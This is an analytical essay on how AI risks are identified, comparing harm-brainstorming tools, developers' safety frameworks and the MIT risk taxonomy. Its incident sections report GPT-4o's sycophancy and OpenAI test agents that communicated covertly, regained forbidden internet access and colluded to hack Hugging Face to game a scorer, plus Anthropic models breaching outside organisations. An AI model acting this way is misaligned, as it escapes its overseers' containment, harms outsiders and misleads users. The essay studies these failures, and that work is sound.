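Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. It displays news about related incidents next to the prompt. A language model also suggests how people might use the application, whom each use could affect and what harm might result. Users can edit the suggestions or add their own. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, suggests only one affected group for each use.

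Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested it on 42 people whom they recruited at Google. Each person did three exercises:

1. List the harms of an email summariser without help, in up to 10 minutes.
2. List the harms of a system that detects toxic text, in up to 25 minutes, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide.
3. List the harms of an article summariser without help, in up to 10 minutes.

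The guide combined questions from Microsoft about possible harms with a taxonomy of 20 categories of harm, so it was the closest thing in the trial to an ordinary risk catalogue. The table compares the third exercise with the first.

| Help in the second exercise | People | Average change in harms named without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

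The gains are large, since participants averaged only about six harms per exercise across the study. They lasted for at least ten minutes after the researchers removed the tool.

Participants seem to have learned a procedure. Before using Farsight, most began by thinking about how the system might fail. Afterwards, more of them began with who might use the application and for what, and then considered who else might be harmed. One participant said that moving from uses to affected people and then to harms was better than "bouncing around". This fits the earlier laboratory findings that broad categories hinder people's thinking less than specific examples do.

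Taxonomies may still be useful despite the written guide's result. Some participants said that the taxonomy had become a "mental checklist". Three named markedly fewer harms after using the guide, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it had tired them out. The trial had no group that worked without help, so it can't show how much people would have improved or tired just from doing the exercises.

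The study also compared what people produced while they had help. The 28 people who tried both the guide and a version of Farsight listed about four more harms with Farsight. That gap is weaker evidence of what they could imagine themselves, because it includes harms that the language model suggested and the participants merely accepted.

Seven raters, four of whom were among the paper's authors, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which tool people had used. Their ratings showed no significant change in either. However, the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, with scores of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real fall or rise in quality.

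A tool like Farsight could also make people's searches more alike, since a language model may offer many users the same suggestion. Farsight sometimes suggested that human resources departments might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants, and several participants took up the idea, though in different ways. Some imagined employers checking social media, while another thought only of cover letters.

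One participant combined two other suggestions, that moderators might use the detector and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. This led the participant to a new harm, that hate groups might send death threats to moderators who censor them. A suggestion can therefore lead to a harm that is not on the list. But the main results are averages per person, so they can't show whether the 14 people with Farsight together named more distinct harms than the 14 with the guide.

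### AHA! and RiskRAG

Other researchers have used language models to produce the list itself. *AHA!* (2023), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, describes a tool that pairs common kinds of faulty AI behaviour with the people they might affect. It turns each pair into a short story that leaves out the harm, which online workers or a language model then fill in. They wrote 4,113 examples of harm for five AI applications. The workers and the model together gave more diverse examples than either did alone, which supports combining different kinds of searchers.

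Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine responsible AI professionals. The tool showed several of them harms that they believed they would not have thought of themselves. Like the air traffic experts, they disagreed about whether to use such a list at the start or as a later check. They also pointed out that users could end up reviewing a very long list instead of thinking up harms.

*RiskRAG* (2025), by Pooja Rao and colleagues, describes a tool that drafts reports on the risks of AI models. The tool draws on 450,000 model cards (documents that describe AI models) and about 600 real incidents. In a trial with 50 developers, participants preferred its reports to standard model cards. A later trial, with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, found that the reports made people more careful in choosing a model. Neither result shows whether people found risks the tool had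 not named.

Rao and colleagues also found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those contained risk text copied from a small set of other cards. Developers can therefore end up listing the same risks even without an official catalogue, and in that case a shared catalogue would reduce variety only slightly.

### What each trial measured

The trials measured different outcomes, and only overlap between participants bears directly on joint coverage. In this table, "novelty" means that a trial checked whether people found anything that their list or instructions did not name.

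| Trial | Quantity | Quality | Novelty | Overlap between participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security catalogues for the control tower | counted, but not used to judge success | yes, assessors' marks | no | no, only an onlooker's remark |
| Pincus's fraud questionnaire | yes, signs considered | yes, judgement of fraud risk | no | yes, uniformity of the signs |
| Asare and Wright's fraud checklist | no | yes, risk ratings and planned tests | no | no |
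| Porter, Votta and Basili's reading methods | yes, share of known faults | no | yes, faults outside a reviewer's scenario | indirectly, through team totals |
| Regnell, Runeson and Thelin's perspectives | yes, share of known faults | no | no | yes, between the three groups |
| Farsight | yes, harms per person | yes, but raters rarely agreed | no | not in the main results |
| AHA! | yes, harms generated | yes, partly through interviews | only in interviewees' opinions | between workers and the model, not between analysts |
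| RiskRAG | no | yes, users' ratings and choices | no | no |

The control tower experiments could still provide a direct answer. Someone with access to the 15 professionals' lists could pool them by type of catalogue, merge the duplicates and count the distinct threats in each group. Labunets and colleagues have not published the lists, because they must protect their industrial partners' confidentiality, but they offer example data on request. With only five people per group, the counts would be rough estimates, but they would show whether the domain-specific catalogue's higher marks came with more variety or less.

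## What developers' published frameworks show

Most of the trials with analysts did not record whether different people found the same things. Developers' safety frameworks are a rougher source, but they let readers compare what companies have decided to test for. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three.

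### The three earliest frameworks

Google has one document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which it last updated in April. OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but no replacement seems to have appeared since. The latest known version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses its models, followed in August.

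| Developer | Risk categories | How it says it looks for other risks | Outside catalogue named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | "we continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" | none, but it mentions "internal risk taxonomies" |
| OpenAI (legal framework) | cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | "a holistic risk assessment process" | none |
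| Anthropic | misalignment in high-stakes settings; automation of AI research; novel biological and chemical weapons | argues that its "threat modeling is sufficient" for misalignment | none in the policy's published version history |

Anthropic probably tests for more risks than its row shows. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate framework for its legal duties. Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, so it must assess all four specified risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

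OpenAI cites the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO 42001 standard, but these mainly cover how an organisation should manage risks. Neither OpenAI nor Google names the MIT repository or the International AI Safety Report when describing how it identifies risks, though their staff may still have read them. Google considers "relevant external research", which could include both. Its researchers also wrote six of the MIT repository's source documents, so its internal taxonomies may contain much of the same material.

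### How the developers look for other risks

Google DeepMind describes a process much like the first track of the Code. It identifies risks its models could pose, analyses their characteristics and decides which could be significant or severe. It considers the models' capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are also the headings in the Code's list of risk sources. Google then names the four domains where it thinks such risks are most likely, "based on early research", and promises to keep looking for others. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may change the domains.

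OpenAI relies on its own research and signals and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, government agencies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It doesn't explain how any of these would lead it to a fifth category. OpenAI was more explicit in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, which made a continual search for "unknown-unknowns" one of its five elements.

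Both companies focus on foreseeable harm. Google sets its main thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". This focus is understandable, because it is hard to set a threshold for a danger that nobody has imagined. But it means that an open-ended search for hazards has to happen before the procedures that the companies describe in detail.

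Anthropic, by contrast, searches for unknown forms of a known hazard, misalignment. In its August report, the company argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. (A model with pervasive misalignment would pursue the wrong goals in most situations.) Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, on experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and on how it trained and tested its current models. It also acknowledges that some misalignment might appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than it expects. This search could reveal a model that hides its abilities, but it is much less likely to uncover a different kind of hazard.

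### Mapping the categories onto the MIT subdomains

The frameworks cover more or less of the MIT taxonomy depending on how generously one reads them. Under a strict rule, a subdomain counts as covered if the developer sets a threshold or makes a dedicated assessment for the harm or behaviour in its title. Safeguards don't count, nor do factors that only make another harm worse.

| MIT subdomain | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
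|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | yes | yes | yes |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | yes | yes | not in the categories above |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | yes | yes | yes |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | yes | yes | yes |

Four of the 24 subdomains are each covered by at least two of the three developers. None of the developers covers any of the other 20.

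| MIT domain | Subdomains | Covered by any of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 2 |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 0 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 4 |

A looser rule would add perhaps four more. Google's manipulation level could count towards "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and its concern that faster AI research would reduce society's ability to manage AI could count towards "governance failure". The companies' plans to protect their models from theft might count towards security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's concern about models that evade monitoring might count towards lack of transparency. Even then, about two thirds of the taxonomy would fall outside all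 three frameworks.

The 20 uncovered subdomains are a maximum, because adding the frameworks of the other nine developers that METR counted, which include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, could only reduce that number. But these three frameworks overlap so much that the other two cover no subdomain that Google's doesn't, whereas five of the MIT source documents picked at random would together cover about 19.

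Much of this overlap comes from the frameworks' purpose. Slattery and colleagues collected lists of AI risks of every severity, while developers write safety frameworks for the most severe ones. Google states that its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside its framework. A framework therefore shows what a developer has publicly committed to test for. The developer may have searched for many more hazards and dropped them or assigned them to another team, so the published categories can't show how well developers cover real hazards, individually or together.

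A hazard can be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of systemic risk and still fit no category in its framework. The definition includes a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage or losses. If a model gave farmers across a continent the same bad planting advice, the failed harvest could easily exceed that amount. But it would involve no attack, no intent to manipulate the farmers, and no loss of control over the model.

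### When the categories first appeared

If the main catalogues had caused the convergence, the shared categories should have appeared after them. Anthropic (2026) dates its first policy to September 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists three earlier versions of the company's framework, the first from May 2024.

The timeline below sets each company's first framework beside the Code and the two main catalogues.

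| Date | Document | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | first policy from Anthropic | (the earliest framework) |
| December 2023 | first framework from OpenAI | cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy |
| May 2024 | first framework from Google DeepMind | autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning research |
| August 2024 | MIT AI Risk Repository | 23 subdomains, later 24 |
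| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | the four specified risks |

Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI were therefore in developers' frameworks before either catalogue existed. The catalogues can't be why developers first included these hazards, though they may have helped to keep them in.

The catalogues' content also fits poorly with the idea that they caused the convergence. Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain in the MIT source documents, yet none of the three developers makes it a category. They also have no categories for reliability or the labour market, which both have chapters in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The developers could have read both catalogues and dropped any risks that seemed not severe enough, but then their shared severity test did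 more than the catalogues to make their lists alike.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level

Harmful manipulation is the best test case, because Google added it after the catalogues and the Code had appeared. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, covered misuse and deceptive alignment (a model hiding its real goals) but had no critical capability level for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The third version, published on 22 September 2025, added one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google uses the term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

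The level applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had built a new set of evaluations for this, including studies with human participants.

Listing manipulation in a shared catalogue was evidently not enough to make it a category in the framework. The MIT repository had listed influence at scale and targeted manipulation since August 2024, six months before the framework version that left manipulation out. Google's own researchers had written about related harms even earlier, in the taxonomy on which the MIT team based its domains.

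The Code came out in July 2025, a little over two months before the new level, and uses the same name, "harmful manipulation". Google is a signatory, so it had to assess this risk whatever its own analysis concluded. Two months is a short time to design studies with human participants, but Google could have started from an earlier draft. METR had written a model framework around the third draft by April 2025.

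Google's own research is a serious rival explanation. The company presented the level as building on its earlier work on how generative AI manipulates people, and it has continued that work. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a method with three phases:

1. Recruit participants and measure their attitudes.
2. Assign them at random to a comparison without AI, to a model that the researchers have explicitly told to steer them, or to one without that instruction.
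3. Measure their attitudes and behaviour again, then explain the study to them.

The researchers measure efficacy (whether the model changes people) and propensity (how readily it tries to manipulate them).

The two explanations are compatible. Research gave Google a way to test for manipulation, and the Code probably influenced when the level appeared and what Google called it. The dates can't prove the Code's influence, since Google might have added the level anyway. Google's definition also differs from the Code's, which mentions large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

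The new category is less developed than the others. In April 2026 Google DeepMind still labelled the level "exploratory" and warned that it might change substantially.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework before Google added a similar category. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four original categories in 2023, but in April 2025 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would handle it outside the framework. Both main catalogues were available by then, and both covered manipulation.

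OpenAI had also introduced five criteria for its main categories. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion is hard to measure before release because its effect depends on who uses a model, on whom and for how long. Persuasion also tends to work gradually.

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in the framework that OpenAI (2026) published to explain how its practices align with new laws. The framework's definition of cyber offence includes a phrase from the Code, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which METR's model framework also uses. Its definition of loss of control follows California's law in adding conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

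The legal duty brought manipulation back as a risk category but did not make it easier to measure. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, though OpenAI's public document only summarises the framework it uses for the Code.

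Persuasion was a category before the catalogues appeared, was removed afterwards, and returned when the law required it. This sequence fits poorly with the theory that catalogues drive what developers test for.

### Shared research, people and measurements

Developers chose some categories in 2023 and 2024, before the Code existed, so law can't explain those choices. One likely reason for them is that the companies read the same research and each other's frameworks. Google DeepMind says its framework is "informed by the broader conversation" on such documents and links to pages by Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI credits METR's original proposal. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it hoped others would draw inspiration from its policy.

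Developers do work from shared lists, but the lists they acknowledge are each other's frameworks, which are much narrower than the MIT repository. A company that starts from three competitors' frameworks will see four subdomains, compared with 24 in the repository. Starting from the repository instead could widen its search, even though both sources are shared.

Shared staff and evaluators may also carry ideas about danger from one developer to another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR has helped to shape the policies of companies whose models it also tests. But the frameworks don't record who proposed a category, so this influence can't be separated from that of published research.

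The preference for measurable risks is clearest within CBRN. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development can't be fully studied outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, are high. Its 2025 framework made nuclear and radiological risks a research category. METR's model framework also leaves them out of its example tier, because nuclear material is hard to obtain and radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people. Anthropic's current threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons. The three organisations have narrowed the category in much the same way. They may all be right, but if they are wrong, their tests will all have the same gap.

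Shared research and developers' reading of each other's work best explain the early risk categories, and legal duties best explain the convergence on manipulation since 2025. How easily a risk can be measured helps explain which categories get detailed thresholds. The MIT repository and the International AI Safety Report are not needed to explain any of these patterns, although they may have influenced the frameworks without leaving a trace in them.

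### Categories that one developer added alone

If shared lists had stopped developers from thinking for themselves, new categories would be rare. In fact each of the three has added something of its own:

- OpenAI made persuasion a category in 2023. In 2025 it made "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could, a research category.
- Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.
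- Google added an early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness in April 2026. It applies when a model understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control.

These additions are evidence against the strongest version of the narrowing claim. They also spread between companies. Anthropic's 2026 report discusses sandbagging, and OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers mention situational awareness and stealth. This spread benefits everyone if the hazard is real, and it depends on companies sharing their findings.

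However, persuasion falls under what the Code now calls harmful manipulation, and the others fall under loss of control. The developers have divided familiar dangers more finely, mostly in areas where they already had research teams. Google's concern about AI research goes a little further, because it includes the possibility that progress becomes too fast for society to govern, even if every model obeys its developer.

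The Code does not seem to have led the three developers to drop any risk category outside its four, but they had hardly any such categories to drop. It increased the number of developers with a public commitment on manipulation. A compulsory list therefore seems to have widened the range of categories in individual developers' commitments, with no visible reduction in the range they cover collectively. The frameworks don't show whether the staff who now work on manipulation would otherwise have looked for new hazards.

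### METR's model framework

Companies that don't want to write a framework from scratch can copy METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is in the public domain. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code. The August 2025 version gives every developer the same text on identifying risks.

The text has two steps that closely follow the Code. In "risk enumeration", the developer reviews the Code's five broad types of risk. In "risk selection", it always keeps the four specified risks and decides which others to add.

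METR condensed the Code's 37 sources of risk into 27: 11 capabilities, eight propensities and eight affordances. It merged some similar items but left out others, including control of physical systems and the vulnerability of the affected environment. The item on vulnerability might prompt a developer to think about crops or ecosystems. If several companies copied METR's text, they would all miss that prompt.

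The August version also gave examples of other risks, including non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power. The November version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) no longer lists them at that step and names only the five broad types. The laboratory experiments on partial lists suggest that this could matter, because people tend to underweight possibilities that a list doesn't name. But a team with no examples to copy might think of more varied risks.

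METR states in the November version that it doesn't believe the framework is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the framework if regulation did not require one. A colour key marks which passages come from the Code, which from California's law and which from neither, so a developer can see where it has room to depart from the text.

It is hard to tell how many companies have used it. OpenAI's framework shares phrases with it, but the phrases in both could have come directly from the Code.

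In the August version, the imaginary developer promises to describe in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. If several companies published such lists, their searches would be easier to compare. Researchers could pool the lists, remove duplicates and see how much each company had added. They could also tell a hazard that nobody had thought of from one that every company had considered and rejected.

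### Governance documents on the same map

In April 2026, the MIT team and CSET extended this kind of comparison to laws and standards by mapping more than 1,000 governance documents from AGORA, a collection that CSET maintains. The taxonomies cover risks, the actors involved, industry sectors, stages in an AI system's life, legislative status and technical scope. CSET's announcement gives no figures for how many documents address each risk, so it does not show whether governments concentrate on the same few subdomains as developers.

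AGORA could help answer that because it also contains companies' own policies, including early versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. Researchers could compare these with laws from the same year, using the same categories. If the laws of 2023 and 2024 covered many more subdomains than the frameworks did, developers would have narrowed their commitments even though wider official lists were available. If both covered the same few subdomains, the more likely cause would be research and public debate that influenced both lawmakers and developers.

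## Whether the catalogues named what later went wrong

After an incident, anyone can check whether a catalogue had already named the hazard and whether the developer had tested for it.

Suppose a driver works through a checklist before a long trip, and her car still breaks down because of a worn fan belt. The list could have failed her in three ways:

- Unlisted: it didn't mention the belt.
- Untested: it mentioned the belt, but she didn't look at it.
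- Too broad: it said only "check the engine", so she never thought of the belt.

A longer catalogue helps only with unlisted hazards. If a hazard is listed but untested, the developer needs to test more, and if an entry is too broad, it needs to be rewritten.

### Model cards, research lists and incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers warn about, the risks researchers list and the harms the press has reported.

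The developers' warnings came from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks, limitations, bias or a similar subject. But 54,448 of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer hadn't replaced the template's placeholder text. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risk.

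Rao and colleagues processed these cards as follows:

1. They had a language model, GPT-4o, extract each risk as a short phrase, such as "underperforms on non-English languages".
2. They had GPT-4o sort the risks into the seven MIT domains three times, and kept an answer only if it came up at least twice.
3. They removed duplicates with software and then by hand, which left 2,863 different risks.

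GPT-4o agreed with human coders on 90% of 50 sampled cards when extracting risks and on 84% of 50 sampled risks when sorting them.

The researchers' list was the first version of the MIT repository, with 967 entries. The incidents were all 869 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, as of January 2025. The table shows how the entries and incidents divide among the domains.

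| MIT domain | Developers' warnings | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40% with AI system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
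| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use was the risk that developers under-reported most. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents, but malicious use of all kinds makes up only about 4% of developers' warnings. Developers also gave too little attention to privacy and security. Researchers under-reported misinformation, which makes up 6% of their entries but 13% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use, but researchers under-reported it only slightly.

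Researchers wrote far more about socioeconomic and environmental harm than one would expect from the incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis as forward-looking, arguing that such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

These percentages measure emphasis, not coverage, since a repository covers fraud even if only one of its entries names it. The study also couldn't have found an unlisted hazard, because its instructions required GPT-4o to put every incident, even one of an entirely new kind, into one of the seven domains.

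Rao and colleagues counted copied warnings each time they appeared, so a few popular cards may account for much of the developers' column. Many publishers on Hugging Face are not large AI companies, and the study did not include companies' internal records. The column is therefore weak evidence about what a company such as OpenAI looks for.

One entry in the study, a developer's warning that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", is too broad. In a recorded incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The warning fits that fraud, but it would also fit many other harms, and Rao and colleagues say it does not help prevent them. They recommend that every risk entry at least describe the situation in which harm might occur.

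They also recommend that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets" when they assess risks, and their figures give this some support. The MIT repository devotes 12% of its entries to privacy and security, so it could remind developers of a subject that most of them leave out, though they didn't test whether it would.

### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users instead of helping them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

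The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The nearest subdomain in the MIT repository is "overreliance and unsafe use", which has been included since August 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now defines it as users trusting AI systems too much or becoming emotionally dependent on them. This definition describes the effect on the user but not the model behaviour that causes it, and none of the 24 subdomain definitions mentions sycophancy. A tester working from it might study how often lonely people use a chatbot and not check whether the chatbot praises a foolish plan. The EU Code, published less than three months after the update, doesn't list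 sycophancy among its ten propensities either.

OpenAI did not need a catalogue to identify sycophancy as a hazard. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before a release, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the lack of a sycophancy evaluation with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

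Before the release, some expert testers who had simply been using the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal evaluations, which had missed the problem, looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

This is also the clearest of the three cases in which a list acted as a limit. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and potential frontier models also had checks for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Sycophancy was not in any category that could easily block a release. However, these categories were OpenAI's own, so the case doesn't show that a shared catalogue would have the same effect. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy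 and to consider blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

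| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using this improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking test but don't stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline after agents have compromised it |
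| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents, and discloses this the next day |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the main findings.

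Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

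#### The nearest entries

The closest match is the MIT repository's subdomain on multi-agent risks. The repository's team probably added it in April 2025, and almost certainly by the last update that December, seven months before the intrusion. In December 2024, the team still described adding new categories as a stretch goal for 2025. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025), a project page for that year's AI Action Summit, lists 23 subdomains, and multi-agent risks is the 24th. An index by the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists a report on changes to the database in April 2025.

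By then, other published lists also included the hazard. *Multi Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The EU Code, which OpenAI signed, has listed collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk since July 2025. But few lawmakers had addressed the hazard. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's mapping of the AGORA documents, multi-agent risks were among the five least covered subdomains.

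The MIT definition includes collusion, cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities, so it is much more specific than "overreliance" was for GPT-4o. But a tester reading it would probably start with products where several agents are supposed to work together. OpenAI trains its models to do that through an official tool. At Hugging Face, the danger came from agents that were supposed to work separately but found each other. The definition was too broad for this incident because it includes nothing about testing whether agents stay separate.

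The incident also combined hazards that the taxonomy lists separately. It puts cheating for a better score under AI systems that pursue their own goals, hacking under dangerous capabilities, and collusion under multi-agent risks. A developer could have tested for each and still not asked what would happen if hundreds of agents worked together to hack so that they could cheat. The incident happened before release, and very few of the repository's entries describe intentional harm by an AI system at that stage.

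#### What OpenAI tested and what its staff saw

OpenAI was testing for the listed hazard, offensive cyber ability, when the intrusion happened. It did not create an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around such a test until afterwards. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, so the danger was much greater in the test environment than in the released product.

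Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run, but OpenAI discovered this only by looking back through the models' recorded reasoning. This suggests that no test was tracking it at the time. However, OpenAI had foreseen that models might try to reach the internet, and had isolated them partly for that reason.

People at the company also saw the behaviour before it did any damage outside. The staff who responded to the June alert knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A catalogue alone cannot prevent such a failure, but an entry describing the pattern might have helped staff see why the message board mattered.

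### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The nearest MIT subdomain is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which has been in the repository since 2024. Its definition includes cyber offence and allows for harm from a failure in the AI system. But none of the repository's 24 subdomain definitions includes harm to outsiders from a test itself. Depending on how strictly the entry is read, it either covers this hazard too broadly or doesn't list it.

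Anthropic was already testing its models' hacking ability, so it had a test that matched the entry. To prevent these breaches, it needed a reliable check that the tests could not reach anyone outside. The models reached real organisations, so any such check failed. The word "misconfigured" implies that Anthropic had intended to keep the tests contained, so it probably knew of the danger in general terms.

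Two developers harmed outsiders within a few months while testing for the same listed hazard. They may not have been unusual. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. This suggests that developers may tend to overlook the same difficult hazards, but it doesn't show that a shared list was the reason.

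The Code's compulsory list includes cyber offence, which gave signatories a reason to run the kind of test that caused the harm. That is a poor argument for leaving cyber offence off the list, because without such tests companies would know less about what their models can do. OpenAI's test for a listed hazard also exposed a form of collusion that no MIT subdomain described, though some of the harm from the test fell on Hugging Face.

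### The hindsight problem

After an incident, it is usually easy to find a category that fits, and an entry as broad as "AI might cause harm" would fit every incident. If uniform planting advice from a model ruined a continent's crops, people could say that the MIT repository had already listed the risk under "lack of capability or robustness". But nobody reading that label beforehand would have known to ask the model for planting advice for a thousand different farms and compare the answers.

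Experts also disagree about which category an event belongs to. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used 24 short scenarios based on reported incidents, each written to illustrate one of 12 failure modes, or recurring ways in which generative AI goes wrong. After eight experts reviewed the scenarios, the researchers moved two to a different failure mode and noted other plausible ones for four more. A quarter of the scenarios, then, did not clearly fit only the failure mode they were written for. Real incidents are messier, and whoever matches them to a catalogue can choose the entry that fits best.

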